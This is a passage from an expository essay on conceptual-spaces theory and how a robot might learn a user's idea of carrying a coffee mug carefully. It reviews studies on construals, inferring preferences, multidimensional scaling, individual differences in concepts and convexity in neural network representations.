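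In their example, Oscar pulls a sledge to the top of a hill. Gravity and friction act against the pull, so the sledge does not move in exactly the direction of Oscar's force. A result can also be a movement in a domain other than physical space. When an apple ripens, its point moves from green to red in the colour domain and from sour to sweet in the taste domain.

The start and end points are sometimes not enough to describe a change. For example, a person who walks from one park gate to another has crossed the park only if the route goes through it. Warglien and colleagues therefore represent a path as a chain of smaller changes. In the simplest case, they represent a goal as a region of the patient's space that contains the states the agent wants. The agent then chooses forces that it expects to move the patient into that region.

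They do not discuss the mug, but the model can be applied to it as follows.

| Part of the event | Carrying the mug |
|---|---|
| Agent | The robot arm |
| Patient | The mug with the coffee in it |
| Force vector | The forces with which the gripper holds, lifts and moves the mug |
| Counterforces | Gravity, and the coffee's resistance to changes in speed |
| Result vector | The mug's change of place, and any change in how much coffee it holds |
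| Path | The mug's positions and tilts along the way |
| Goal region | The mug upright, still full and within the user's reach |

Warglien and colleagues treat adverbs as restrictions on these parts. For example, "softly" restricts pushing a door to smaller forces, and "crookedly" restricts the path of someone crossing a park. "Carefully" would restrict both the forces and the path, allowing only gentle accelerations and routes that stay clear of the laptop.

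The laptop does not appear in the table. If the carry goes well, nothing happens to the laptop, so it is not a patient. It would be one in a different event, where coffee spills on it. To represent a careful carry, the robot must therefore also represent the spill it should prevent. The model allows extra objects and forces but does not determine which ones a person will consider.

A general event category, such as pushing a mug, also includes a mapping from forces to results. Gärdenfors, Jost and Warglien (2018), in *From Actions to Effects*, propose three constraints on this mapping. Larger forces must produce larger results, small changes in force must produce small changes in the result, and intermediate forces must produce intermediate results. A robot that has pushed a mug with forces of one and three newtons could then estimate the result of two newtons. But a mug pushed near its rim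 rocks back into place below a certain force and falls over just above it, which violates the second constraint. Warglien and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their basic model, which cannot express the changes described by verbs such as "break", "cut" and "melt", though they expect that an extension could handle them.

Warglien and colleagues propose that the meaning of a verb depends on only one domain. For example, "wipe" describes how someone acts but not whether the table ends up clean, while "clean" describes the result but not how someone achieved it. Gärdenfors (2019) describes this as basically a distinction between cause and effect. If each verb covers only one domain, no single verb fully describes an event. A user who tells the robot to "move the mug over here" has therefore specified a change of place but not the forces, which the robot has to fill in from its own representation.

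### Functions and robots

Gärdenfors defines an object's function as the set of actions people can perform with it. People can sit on a stool, a chair or a sofa, but can lie down only on the sofa. Since each action concept is a region of force patterns, a function is a collection of such regions. This collection depends on the object's state. For example, a person can turn an empty mug upside down to put it on a shelf, but not a full one.

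Gärdenfors wants robots to use these representations. In *Robotic semantics based on conceptual spaces*, he proposes events as a robot's basic structures of meaning, each with an agent, an action, a patient and a result. He also refers to an implementation involving communication with iCub, a humanoid robot. In his talk on how robots generalise, he criticises SayCan, a system in which a language model makes plans from a limited set of pretrained skills. He compares these skills to small islands in the space of actions, because a robot trained to pick up an apple and a bucket cannot adapt to other forms of picking up. He suggests that robots should learn as children do, by playing with objects, in an action space built from forces and from properties such as shape, mass and friction. This is a proposal, and SayCan predates the vision-language-action models that many robots now use.

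An earlier robot system learned goals that resemble the event model's goal regions. In *Towards Grounding Concepts for Transfer in Goal Learning from Demonstration*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had five people teach a robot called Simon to tidy a table, for example by placing green tea bags on the right side. Simon compared the scene before and after each demonstration to learn which conditions an object had to meet at the start and what had to be true at the end. Each condition on a measured quantity was a region around a most typical value.

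The robot then reused regions such as "on the shelf" in later tasks. This helped very little. In each of three later tasks, goals that used the old regions fitted one more demonstration than goals learned from scratch (32 of 37 instead of 31 in one task). The robot also learned a starting condition that nobody had requested, "on the left side", because the teachers had always picked tea bags from the left to show them moving to the right. Because Simon used only the start and end of each demonstration, it could not have distinguished carrying a mug carefully from carrying it recklessly to the same place.

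### What people leave out when they plan

To fill in the event model for a particular person, a researcher needs to know which objects and effects that person considers. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a study that appeared in *Nature* in 2022, propose that people plan in a simplified version of the situation, which they call a construal. A good construal includes a detail only if it improves the plan enough to justify the mental effort. They define the value of a construal c as

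VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who considers only the details in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real situation, and |c| is the number of details. In the experiments, the details were obstacles in a maze and each step subtracted one point. An obstacle was therefore worth considering only if ignoring it would add more than one step to the route.

In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. They could see every obstacle, and after each maze they rated how aware they had been of each one. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula favoured. Because people might just remember whatever lay near their route, the researchers also designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. After each of these mazes, 78 people saw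 two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was right. The model predicted how accurate and confident they were.

In two control groups that did no planning, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, and 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a planner's route. After the researchers accounted for these groups' answers, the model still explained part of the planners' memory. In another version of the experiment, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants pointed at them with the mouse, and people were more likely to uncover the ones the model predicted. The researchers also compared the model with ten alternative predictors, including distance from the route and by-products of searching for a path. On each of nine measures, removing their own model reduced the fit the most or second most.

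This is strong evidence that people plan selectively in mazes. However, the researchers knew every detail a construal could contain, and these were all of one kind. Their program found the best construal by trying every combination of obstacles. Seven obstacles give only 128 combinations, but a real desk has far more details and would give far more combinations. Ho and colleagues do not present this search as a description of how people arrive at a construal.

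### Mistaking an oversight for a preference

If people plan in a simplified version of the situation, an observer who ignores this can misread their behaviour. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, using simulated walkers in three mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some blocks had notches, lighter squares that a walker could pass through. Some walkers knew this, and others treated every block as solid. In two of the mazes, the only way to the pink goal was through a notch, so a walker who preferred pink but did not know about notches went to yellow in those two mazes.

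The researchers compared two programs that tried to infer which goal a walker preferred. The standard one assumed that walkers understood the maze fully, and estimated

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R),

where ζ is the observed path and R is the reward function. The other estimated the reward together with the walker's own understanding of the maze, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

For the walker who wanted pink but overlooked the notches, the standard program confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint program correctly inferred pink. The two programs did about equally well in the other three scenarios.

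One hundred people watched the same paths and answered the same questions. In the difficult scenario, 70% identified the walker's preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the others. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint program's and 0.76 with the standard program's. These correlations are based on only four scenarios, so the standard program's failure in a case that most people got right is more informative. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook notches and would always choose their preferred goal if it seemed reachable. The study therefore shows that people can take another person's construal into account when prompted, but it did not test whether they do so unprompted.

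Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. The limit is proportional to the largest reward, to the mismatch between the real situation and the person's version of it, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. This last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Typical losses may be much smaller than the limit.

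The same mistake could happen at the desk. Suppose a newspaper hides the laptop while the user demonstrates carrying coffee, and the user guides the robot's arm straight over the laptop. A robot that assumes the user was aware of everything on the desk would conclude that the user does not mind coffee passing over laptops. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies how to infer what a person attends to from their behaviour, and illustrates construals with a driver who overtakes another car and must also consider traffic in the passing lane.

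### A construal as a set of weights

Leaving something out of a construal resembles giving it no weight in a conceptual space. This connection is a reconstruction, which neither Ho and colleagues nor Gärdenfors makes in the works described here. A researcher could write a construal as a set of weights in the Euclidean distance formula, with a weight of zero for every dimension the person ignores. Suppose two carries have the same tilt and speed, but their distances from the laptop are 0.1 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If laptop distance has a weight of one, the carries are 0.5 apart. If it has a weight of zero, they are at the same point. In one version of Ho and colleagues' model, an obstacle can influence only part of a plan, which would correspond to a weight between zero and one. A weight of 0.25 would put the carries 0.25 apart.

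However, this translation loses the difference between overlooking something and not caring about it. In the model of Ho and colleagues, a construal keeps all the possible positions in the maze and changes only which causes and effects the person expects. Similarly, a user who overlooks the laptop still represents where the mug is but does not expect a spill to damage anything. That user would give laptop distance a weight of zero, and so would a user who has seen the laptop and does not care about it. If someone pointed out the laptop, only the first user would carry the mug differently. Rane and colleagues' walkers differed in this way, so a robot that learned only the weights could repeat the standard program's error. It would need to estimate separately what the user expects to happen and how much the user cares.

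### Order, rules and relations

Many tasks also have structure, such as timing, that is hard to express with points and regions. Warglien and colleagues represent time only implicitly, through the order of changes along a path. Krifka, in *Some Remarks on Event Structure, Conceptual Spaces and the Semantics of Verbs*, objects that such a path does not specify how often someone repeats a back-and-forth movement. It also doesn't distinguish carrying a mug for two seconds from carrying it through the same positions for ten, a difference that matters when the mug is full. Krifka proposes attaching a time to the start and end of each vector. This seems to work, and it makes the order of steps a property of the path.

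Convexity can still be a problem when a task can be done in different ways. Suppose the robot may either fill the mug at the coffee machine and then carry it to the user, or carry the mug over empty and fill it there from a pot. Each state is a pair (location, fill level), where location runs from 0 at the machine to 1 at the user, and fill level runs from 0 for empty to 1 for full. The first path goes from (0, 0) through (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the second from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The path halfway between them goes through (0.5, 0.5), so the robot would be pouring coffee while moving across the room. If "serving coffee" were a convex region of paths, this path would also have to count as an acceptable way to serve coffee.

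The theory also has difficulty representing subgoals. Warglien and colleagues' model can divide a path into smaller events, as when an icicle falls, breaks and melts, but the resulting chain does not record which steps could be reordered or what each step is for. A task hierarchy, a common format in robot planning, records both. For example, it can list "fill the mug" and "deliver the mug" as steps toward the goal "serve coffee" and specify which steps must come first.

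Rules with exceptions are another hard case. One example is "never over the laptop unless the mug is empty", where "over the laptop" means at a distance below 0.2. An empty mug at distance 0 is allowed, and so is a full mug at distance 0.3. Halfway between them is a half-full mug at distance 0.15, which is forbidden, so the allowed region is not convex. It is star-shaped, because a straight line from an empty mug far from the laptop to any allowed case stays inside the region. But an empty mug far from the laptop is an odd prototype for carrying coffee. An engineer could instead define a single dimension, the amount of coffee above the laptop, and require it to be zero. That region is convex, but only because the engineer built the rule into the dimension. A logical format can state the rule in one line, as "if the mug is over the laptop, it must be empty".

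Representing relations between objects takes many more dimensions. The distance between one mug and one laptop is a single number, but ten objects on a desk form 45 pairs, and an eleventh object adds ten more. Distances also cannot show which object plays which part, since the distance between a book and a laptop may be the same whichever is on top. A graph handles both problems by representing each object as a node and each relation, such as "on", as a labelled arrow. Siskind (2001), in *Grounding the Lexical Semantics of Verbs in Visual Perception*, used a logical format to recognise simple verbs in short image sequences. Like Gärdenfors, Siskind starts from forces, but defines each verb by how the force relations between the participants change. In this style, "pick up" could mean that first the table supports the mug, then the hand does.

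The theory of conceptual spaces uses the roles of agent and patient to record who does what to whom. *Event boards as tools for holistic AI* describes a representation that keeps track of these roles along with recipients and instruments. The paper also treats geometric representations as a complement to symbols and neural networks. But roles are not enough to represent a rule containing "never" and "unless", which also depends on how word meanings combine into the meanings of larger expressions. Krifka points out that Warglien and colleagues do not show how word meanings combine in this way.

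Graphs and logical rules have the opposite weakness. They can represent the requirement that the mug must not be near the laptop, but not how near is too near, or that one way of carrying it is only slightly worse than another. A combined format could use regions for terms such as "near" and "empty", and a rule or hierarchy to connect them. Chao and colleagues' robot had a simple version, with several regions joined by "and" but no "unless" or "before". Even if the user and the robot agreed on what counts as near and empty in a combined format, the robot could still carry a full mug over the laptop because it had learned the wrong rule.

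## How a person's conceptual space is measured, and how much people differ

Moullec and Douven (2024), in *Cheaper Spaces*, describe how researchers usually reconstruct a person's conceptual space. They ask people how similar the items in a set are and use the answers to place the items in a similarity space. They then divide this space into concepts, usually with the nearest-prototype rule. Dividing the space is fairly easy, but building it takes most of the time and money, and the result can depend on whom the researchers ask.

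### From judgments to a map

The simplest method is to show people two items at a time and have them rate how different the two are. Researchers can also show three items and ask for the odd one out, or have people arrange many items on a surface, with similar ones close together. Arranging is quick, but a flat surface can show only two dimensions at once. Other methods don't ask for opinions. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched arrays of pictures for the one object that differed from the rest. The researchers assumed that the longer the search took, the more alike the two objects were. Average search times from two halves of the group correlated at 0.91 across all 496 pairs of 32 objects.

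A program then looks for positions whose distances reproduce the judgments, a technique called multidimensional scaling. Write δᵢⱼ for the judged dissimilarity of items i and j, and dᵢⱼ for the distance between their points. The usual measure of misfit is called stress:

stress = √( Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

Both sums run over all pairs. The program starts from some arrangement and moves the points until stress stops falling.

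Suppose a viewer watches three carries of the mug, A, B and C, and rates the difference between A and B as 3, between A and C as 4, and between B and C as 5. On a flat surface these ratings fit exactly, as the sides of a right-angled triangle, and stress is zero. On a line they can't fit, because 3 and 4 would have to add up to 5. The best fit on a line has a stress of about 0.16, so one dimension is too few for this viewer. A common variant of the method uses only the order of the ratings, since people may not use a rating scale evenly. Any order of the ratings for three items fits on a line, so this variant needs many more items to be informative.

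Extra dimensions never make the best fit worse, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. One rule is to leave some judgments out of the fitting and choose the number of dimensions that best predicts them. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, the best model had nine dimensions and predicted 76.9% of the judgments in the test set. But the five best models had between five and nine dimensions, and the similarities between wood samples in the other four correlated with those in the best model at 0.92 on average. The data therefore determined how alike the samples were much better than how many dimensions people used to compare them.

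The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items, and 50 items already form 1,225 pairs. If each item is a ten-second film of a robot carrying a mug, a viewer would need almost seven hours to watch every pair once. Sets of three are far more numerous, and 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets. Researchers can leave out most of these comparisons, because the positions of 50 points on a flat surface can be described with fewer than 100 numbers.

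The instructions matter too. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* asked different groups to choose the odd one out among the same 190 objects, with one group judging by visible properties such as size and colour, another by attributes such as function, and another by where people would find the objects. A researcher studying the mug could similarly ask which carries are alike as ways of bringing someone coffee. If the question named tilt and speed, the answers could not show whether people use those dimensions on their own.

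### Why the axes may mean nothing

Multidimensional scaling with Euclidean distance fixes the points only up to rotation and reflection. Suppose one carry has a tilt of 0.6 and a speed of 0, and another has a tilt of 0 and a speed of 0.8, so that they are 1.0 apart. Rotating the whole space by 45 degrees keeps them 1.0 apart, but the axes become u = (tilt + speed)/√2 and v = (speed − tilt)/√2. Both versions have the same stress, so we cannot tell from the judgments which pair of axes the viewer uses, if either.

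This is harmless for some purposes, because rotation preserves distances and keeps convex regions convex. But a researcher who names an axis from the carries at each end may be naming a mixture of dimensions. Dimension weights also fail. If the viewer becomes more worried about spills, the space should stretch in the direction of tilt, and no change of weights on u and v can do that.

City-block distance doesn't have this problem, because the two carries are 1.4 apart along the original axes but only 1.13 along the rotated ones. The judgments can therefore favour one set of axes, though this helps only if tilt and speed are separable.

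Another solution uses the differences between people. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, list individual-differences scaling, or INDSCAL, among the popular variants of multidimensional scaling. The psychologists J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published the method in 1970. It places the items in one common space and gives each person k a weight for each dimension:

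dᵢⱼ(k) = √( wₖ₁(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + wₖ₂(xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂)² + … )

Suppose one viewer gives tilt a weight of 4 and speed a weight of 1, and another does the reverse. Write Δ for the difference between two carries on a dimension. The first viewer's squared distance is 4Δtilt² + Δspeed². In terms of the rotated axes, this becomes

2.5Δu² + 2.5Δv² − 3ΔuΔv.

The last term is the product of the two differences, and no choice of weights on u and v can produce it. The second viewer's distances contain the same term with a plus sign. Only the original axes, tilt and speed, can fit both viewers' distances using weights alone, so the program will return those axes. If both viewers had the same weights, the axes would remain undetermined.

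INDSCAL assumes that everyone uses the same dimensions and sees each item at the same position on them. It can represent a person who ignores tilt, by giving tilt a weight of zero, but not a person who judges carries by some combination of tilt and speed that nobody else uses. It would still return a common space for a group that included the second person, but the space would fit their answers badly. A successful analysis is therefore only partial evidence that people share dimensions, and researchers have to check the fit for each person as well as for the group.

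### The dimensions of everyday objects

A much larger project measured how people see 1,854 kinds of everyday object. Online workers saw three photographs without captions and chose the object least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) analysed 1,450,119 of these triplets, little more than a thousandth of all possible ones. The researchers excluded a further 8.65% from participants whose answers were unusually fast, biased or empty. Hebart, Contier and colleagues later increased the total to 4.70 million judgments by 12,340 people (*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, 2023).

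Their model gives each object a list of numbers, none below zero and most of them close to zero. To find the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds up the products. Suppose a mug has 1.5 on a dimension for tableware and a bowl has 1.2, while a dog has zero there and a high number only on a dimension for animals. The similarity of mug and bowl is 1.8, and the other two similarities are zero. The model then gives the dog a probability of

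exp(1.8) / (exp(1.8) + exp(0) + exp(0)) = 0.75

of being the odd one out. The preference for zeros also limits rotation, because a turned version of the space would spread each object over more dimensions.

The first 1.46 million judgments yielded 49 dimensions, such as "colorful" and "animal-related". Hebart and colleagues predicted that 4.5 to 5 million would yield about 66.5, and the full set yielded 66. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as one that had mixed greenness with plants. The same mixing could easily happen with the mug. If every fast carry in a set of films were also tilted, the judgments would provide no basis for separating speed from tilt.

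The 66 dimensions predicted 64.1% of held-out choices, where guessing would get a third right. The best possible score is well below 100%, because people disagree. If 17 of 25 people choose the dog, no fixed prediction can be right more than 68% of the time. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that researchers estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, at 67.2% from 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets. Hebart and colleagues report estimates between 67.7% and 68.9%. The model gets nearly nine tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

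This is a good fit to the average person, but one person's answers are much more predictable than the group's. Participants' consistency when they saw the same triplet again put the ceiling for predicting one person's answers at 86%. Hebart and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so people may have remembered their answer. Even so, some of the apparent noise in the group is probably stable disagreement between individuals. The average participant gave only about 380 answers, far too few to fit a separate 66-dimensional space for each person.

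The recovered dimensions are also not always quality dimensions in Gärdenfors's sense. "Colorful" could be one, but in his theory "animal" is a concept, and a concept is a region of the space, not a dimension. Giving a whole category its own axis may be an efficient way for a model to explain choices among dogs, mugs and trucks. Narrower sets of items yield dimensions closer to perceptual qualities. *Core dimensions of human material perception* found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive", in 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of materials.

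Similar methods may work with other kinds of data. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) presents a method that starts from a table of pairwise similarities. The paper converts the same 4.7 million choices into such a table, then tests the method against the 66-dimensional model.

### Cheaper sources of similarity

Few robotics projects could afford millions of judgments. Moullec and Douven note that researchers have trained neural networks on people's judgments to place new items, but that this is still costly and does not work far beyond the training items. They propose instead using semantic vectors, which are lists of numbers that existing programs have already computed for words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. Their results suggest that some sets of vectors approximate human similarity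 judgments quickly and at low cost. Derrac and Schockaert's earlier paper, *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*, applied multidimensional scaling to a large collection of text documents to build a conceptual space for commonsense reasoning.

A robot could use semantic vectors to work out that a mug is more like a bowl than like a laptop. The vectors are less useful for representing careful carrying, because no word means carrying a mug at a tilt of 8 degrees, 20 centimetres from the keyboard. They also give only one overall similarity for each pair, whereas people judge similarity differently depending on why they are comparing things.

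Language models can answer more specific questions. Kawakita (2023) compared the similarities that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assigned to 93 colours with those from people. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on human colour vision, calls the models' structure strikingly similar to that of people with typical colour vision. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison between people and models that can process video. Such a model could perhaps compare thousands of films of a robot carrying a mug. These studies elicited similarities, so a researcher would still have to recover the dimensions by scaling, with its problems of rotation. Even good answers would describe a typical viewer and could be wrong about the robot's owner.

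### Weights, boundaries and dimensions

People can differ in how much weight they give each dimension, where they draw the boundary of a concept, and which dimensions they have at all. Each of these affects a researcher's data in its own way.

| Difference | Example with the mug | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One user worries about spills, another about collisions | Similarity judgments: tilt counts for more with one user, speed with the other |
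| Boundaries | One user calls a tilt of 10 degrees careless, another accepts it | Naming and approval, even if all similarity judgments agree |
| Dimensions | One user notices small jerks in the movement, another cannot tell them apart | Similarity judgments: two carries that differ only in jerks look identical to one user |

In the distance formula, a missing dimension has the same effect as a dimension with a weight of zero. But a user who has been ignoring speed can start paying attention to it when circumstances change. A user who cannot perceive the jerks has no such option, because that dimension is missing from the user's conceptual space.

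Gärdenfors expects people's dimensions to differ to some extent. In the 2004 paper, he treats basic sensory dimensions and ordinary space as partly innate, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that a creature without an inborn sense of similarity could never learn a habit. Children acquire other dimensions later. Two-year-olds can represent whole objects but cannot reason about their dimensions, and three- and four-year-olds confuse "high" with "tall" and "big" with "bright". Learning to separate a liquid's volume from its height adds a dimension to a child's space, just as learning Newtonian mechanics adds mass to an adult's.

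Gärdenfors's main example of cultural difference is time. Some cultures conceive of it as a circle in which the same events keep returning, and in others it is hardly a dimension at all. A line of time with measurable distances is useful mainly for advanced planning and for coordinating with other people. Gärdenfors also discusses the psychologist Jennifer Freyd's suggestion that conceptual spaces may have their structure partly because people need to share knowledge. If so, dimensions that people talk about should vary less from person to person than dimensions they use only in private skills. Carrying a mug is largely a private skill, so people may represent it differently.

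By 2018, Gärdenfors had come to describe even the basic domains of space, objects and actions as learned, within limits set by the brain's organisation. One piece of evidence is that some blind people who regain their sight have trouble perceiving depth. Adults also combine a body-centred representation of space, which guides reaching, with one that is independent of where they stand, which guides navigation. "Behind the laptop" can therefore mean different places to the same person, and a robot on the other side of the desk would have to know which representation the user has in mind.

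In colour, boundaries can vary while dimensions stay much the same. Researchers at Kyoto University collected colour similarity judgments from children aged 3 to 12 and from adults. *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that the structure of these judgments was consistent across ages, with slight differences for certain colours, even though children's use of colour names changes a lot as they grow. The researchers call for further studies with more colours and with children from more diverse cultures.

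Languages also draw colour boundaries differently, but the World Color Survey recorded only names. Jäger's analysis placed them all in one standard colour space, so it assumed that speakers of different languages share the same dimensions and could not test whether they do. The study of gaits in four languages is better evidence, because it measured similarity separately from naming and found much more agreement about similarity than about names.

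### Hidden disagreement about common words

These studies compare groups, which can agree on average while their members differ. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for differences between individuals. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one target, which was an animal such as a penguin or a politician such as Richard Nixon. The participant then saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose which member of each pair was more like the target, for example whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

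Marti and colleagues then grouped people who gave similar answers about the same target. Their statistical model used few groups unless the data justified more, and it allowed for people sometimes contradicting themselves. With up to 100 people per target, they found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a variant was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

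In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, instead of judging similarity. The same analysis gave 6 to 11 variants for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

This is good evidence that people differ in stable ways, at least within one session, but the number of variants is harder to interpret. Marti and colleagues grouped lists of answers without reconstructing anyone's space, so their method cannot separate differences in weights from differences in dimensions. One person may compare penguins with other animals mainly by habitat and another mainly by body plan, even if both people know about both features. If such weights vary smoothly across the population, a model that sorts people into groups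 will still produce several variants, even though there are no sharp divisions. People can also differ in where they draw the boundaries between categories. Marti and colleagues cite a 1973 study by the linguist William Labov, in which people drew the line between cups and bowls at different combinations of height and width, and disagreed most about unusual shapes.

The participants mostly did not know how much they differed. For each answer, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their guesses averaged about two thirds over most of the range of actual agreement, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. So if a robot asked one member of a household whether the others would mind how it carried coffee, it might get a confident but wrong answer. An engineer who took their own idea of careful carrying as the standard for everyone could also be confident and wrong.

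### Matching colours without labels

Most comparisons of two people's spaces assume that the same stimulus has the same place in both. A researcher takes each person's table of dissimilarities, pairs red with red and blue with blue, and computes a correlation. Kawakita and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a program has to match the colours in one space to those in the other using only the distances.

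They collected ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of whom probably had difficulty with red and green. No one rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers combined the answers of 128 people at a time. The program then looked for the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

D and D′ are the dissimilarities in the two groups, and Γᵢₖ is the strength of the match between colour i in one group and colour k in the other. If i matches k and j matches l, the distance from i to j should be about the same as the distance from k to l, and any difference adds to the sum. The method is called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. Because the search can get stuck in a poor solution, the researchers ran it 200 times for each pair of groups and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. They looked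 at which colours the program had paired only after choosing that result.

| Groups compared (20 pairs each) | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour is among the five best |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The large gap between the two columns for matching groups suggests that most errors were confusions between similar shades. After finding a match, the program could rotate one group's space onto the other's, so the rotation problem did not prevent the comparison.

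The matching failed between typical and atypical groups, although in one example their tables of dissimilarities correlated at 0.66 when the researchers paired each colour with itself, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups. Reds and greens lay close together in the atypical group's space and far apart in the typical group's. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, the matching ranged from almost perfect to chance. Two spaces can therefore differ greatly in one part even when their overall correlation is fairly high, which matters when scoring a robot against a person.

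The test does not show what kind of difference this is. An INDSCAL analysis might model the atypical group as giving very low weight to a red-green dimension, but physiological evidence suggests that some of these people lack the dimension, so telling them to attend to it would not help.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen argues that we cannot infer matching experience from matching structure. Language models produce colour similarities that match people's, but it does not follow that they experience colour. Kawakita and colleagues agree that a match is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. This matters little for a robot, which needs to represent which colours its user finds alike but does not need to share the user's experience of them.

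The study also provides no evidence about individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable match between two people would take more than 4,000 judgments from each. Researchers can fit one person's space with less data if they use fewer colours. In Zimnicki and Rogers, *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, each participant compared colours from a set of 58, three at a time, and the researchers fitted a separate three-dimensional space for each person. That space could predict the same person's judgments of items left out of the fitting.

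### One user or many

Averaging people's judgments can produce a space that describes none of them. Suppose half of a group judges carries only by tilt and the other half only by speed, on scales from 0 to 1. They compare three carries: one level and slow, one equally slow but tilted by 0.8, and one level but faster by 0.8. Each half sees the level, slow carry as 0.8 away from one of the other two and identical to the other, so both distances average 0.4. Everyone sees the tilted carry and the fast carry as 0.8 apart. Since 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8, the three carries fit on a line with the level, slow one in the middle. Stress is zero, but the line runs from "tilted and slow" to "level and fast", a dimension that nobody in the group uses. Researchers would find that one dimension is not enough only if they had thought to include a fourth carry that was both tilted and fast.

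The psychologists Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick warned in 1963 that the average person in such an analysis may resemble no actual participant, as Marti and colleagues recount. Averaging does the least harm when people differ only slightly in how they weight the dimensions, and the most when they fall into groups or when some of them lack a dimension. For example, an average colour space would place a red mug and a green mug far apart, even for a colour-blind user who can hardly distinguish them.

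If researchers have already measured a common space for carrying a mug, with tilt, speed and distance from the laptop as its dimensions, a robot that serves one person needs to learn only that person's three weights and boundaries. This should take far fewer answers than measuring a whole personal space. This approach fails for a user who cares about something outside the common space, such as motor noise. No setting of the three weights can explain that user's judgments, so the robot would keep predicting them badly even after many answers. Such persistent errors would be a reason to look for another dimension before asking the user more questions about the existing ones.

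In a shared kitchen, the robot should also keep each user's boundaries separate. If one person accepts tilts of up to 10 degrees and another up to 20, an average limit of 15 is too high for the more cautious person. The robot can instead stay within the region that both people accept. Sometimes no such region exists, as when one person wants the coffee quickly and the other is uncomfortable when the mug moves fast. Measuring both spaces more precisely would not resolve that conflict, so the robot would need a rule for whose preference to follow.

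## Whether trained networks form human-like conceptual spaces

Once researchers have measured a person's conceptual space, the engineer's remaining work depends on how much of its structure networks learn through ordinary training. If networks arrange their inputs in convex regions along dimensions that people use, the engineer can mostly read the robot's representation and adjust a few weights. Otherwise, the engineer has to impose that structure. Most of the evidence comes from networks that process photographs, and it supports convex regions more than it supports human-like dimensions.

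### Convexity, layer by layer

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The same photograph is therefore a point in a different space at every layer. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether classes form convex regions in these spaces. They defined a class by the network's own answers, so the region for "cat" contains every input the network ends up classifying as a cat.

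The Euclidean test takes two inputs from the same class and finds the points that represent them at one layer. It then marks ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them and runs the network's remaining layers on each one. If the inputs are two cat photographs and the network classifies eight of the ten points as "cat", the pair scores 0.8. The score for the class is the average over many pairs.

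Real inputs may lie on a curved surface inside the space, as cities lie on the surface of the Earth, so a straight line between two of them can pass through points that no real input produces. The graph test avoids this by linking every input to its ten nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of inputs along the way that belong to the class.

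The researchers applied both tests to networks for photographs, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, blood cells and movements recorded by wrist-worn sensors. They tested each network after pretraining, in which it learns general patterns from a large amount of mostly unlabelled data, and again after fine-tuning, which continues the training on labelled examples of a particular task. Convexity was well above the level for random labels in every network even before fine-tuning, which generally raised it further.

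Some of this convexity is built in. The last step of a typical classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum and picks the highest. Class k wins wherever

wₖ · x + bₖ ≥ wⱼ · x + bⱼ for every other class j.

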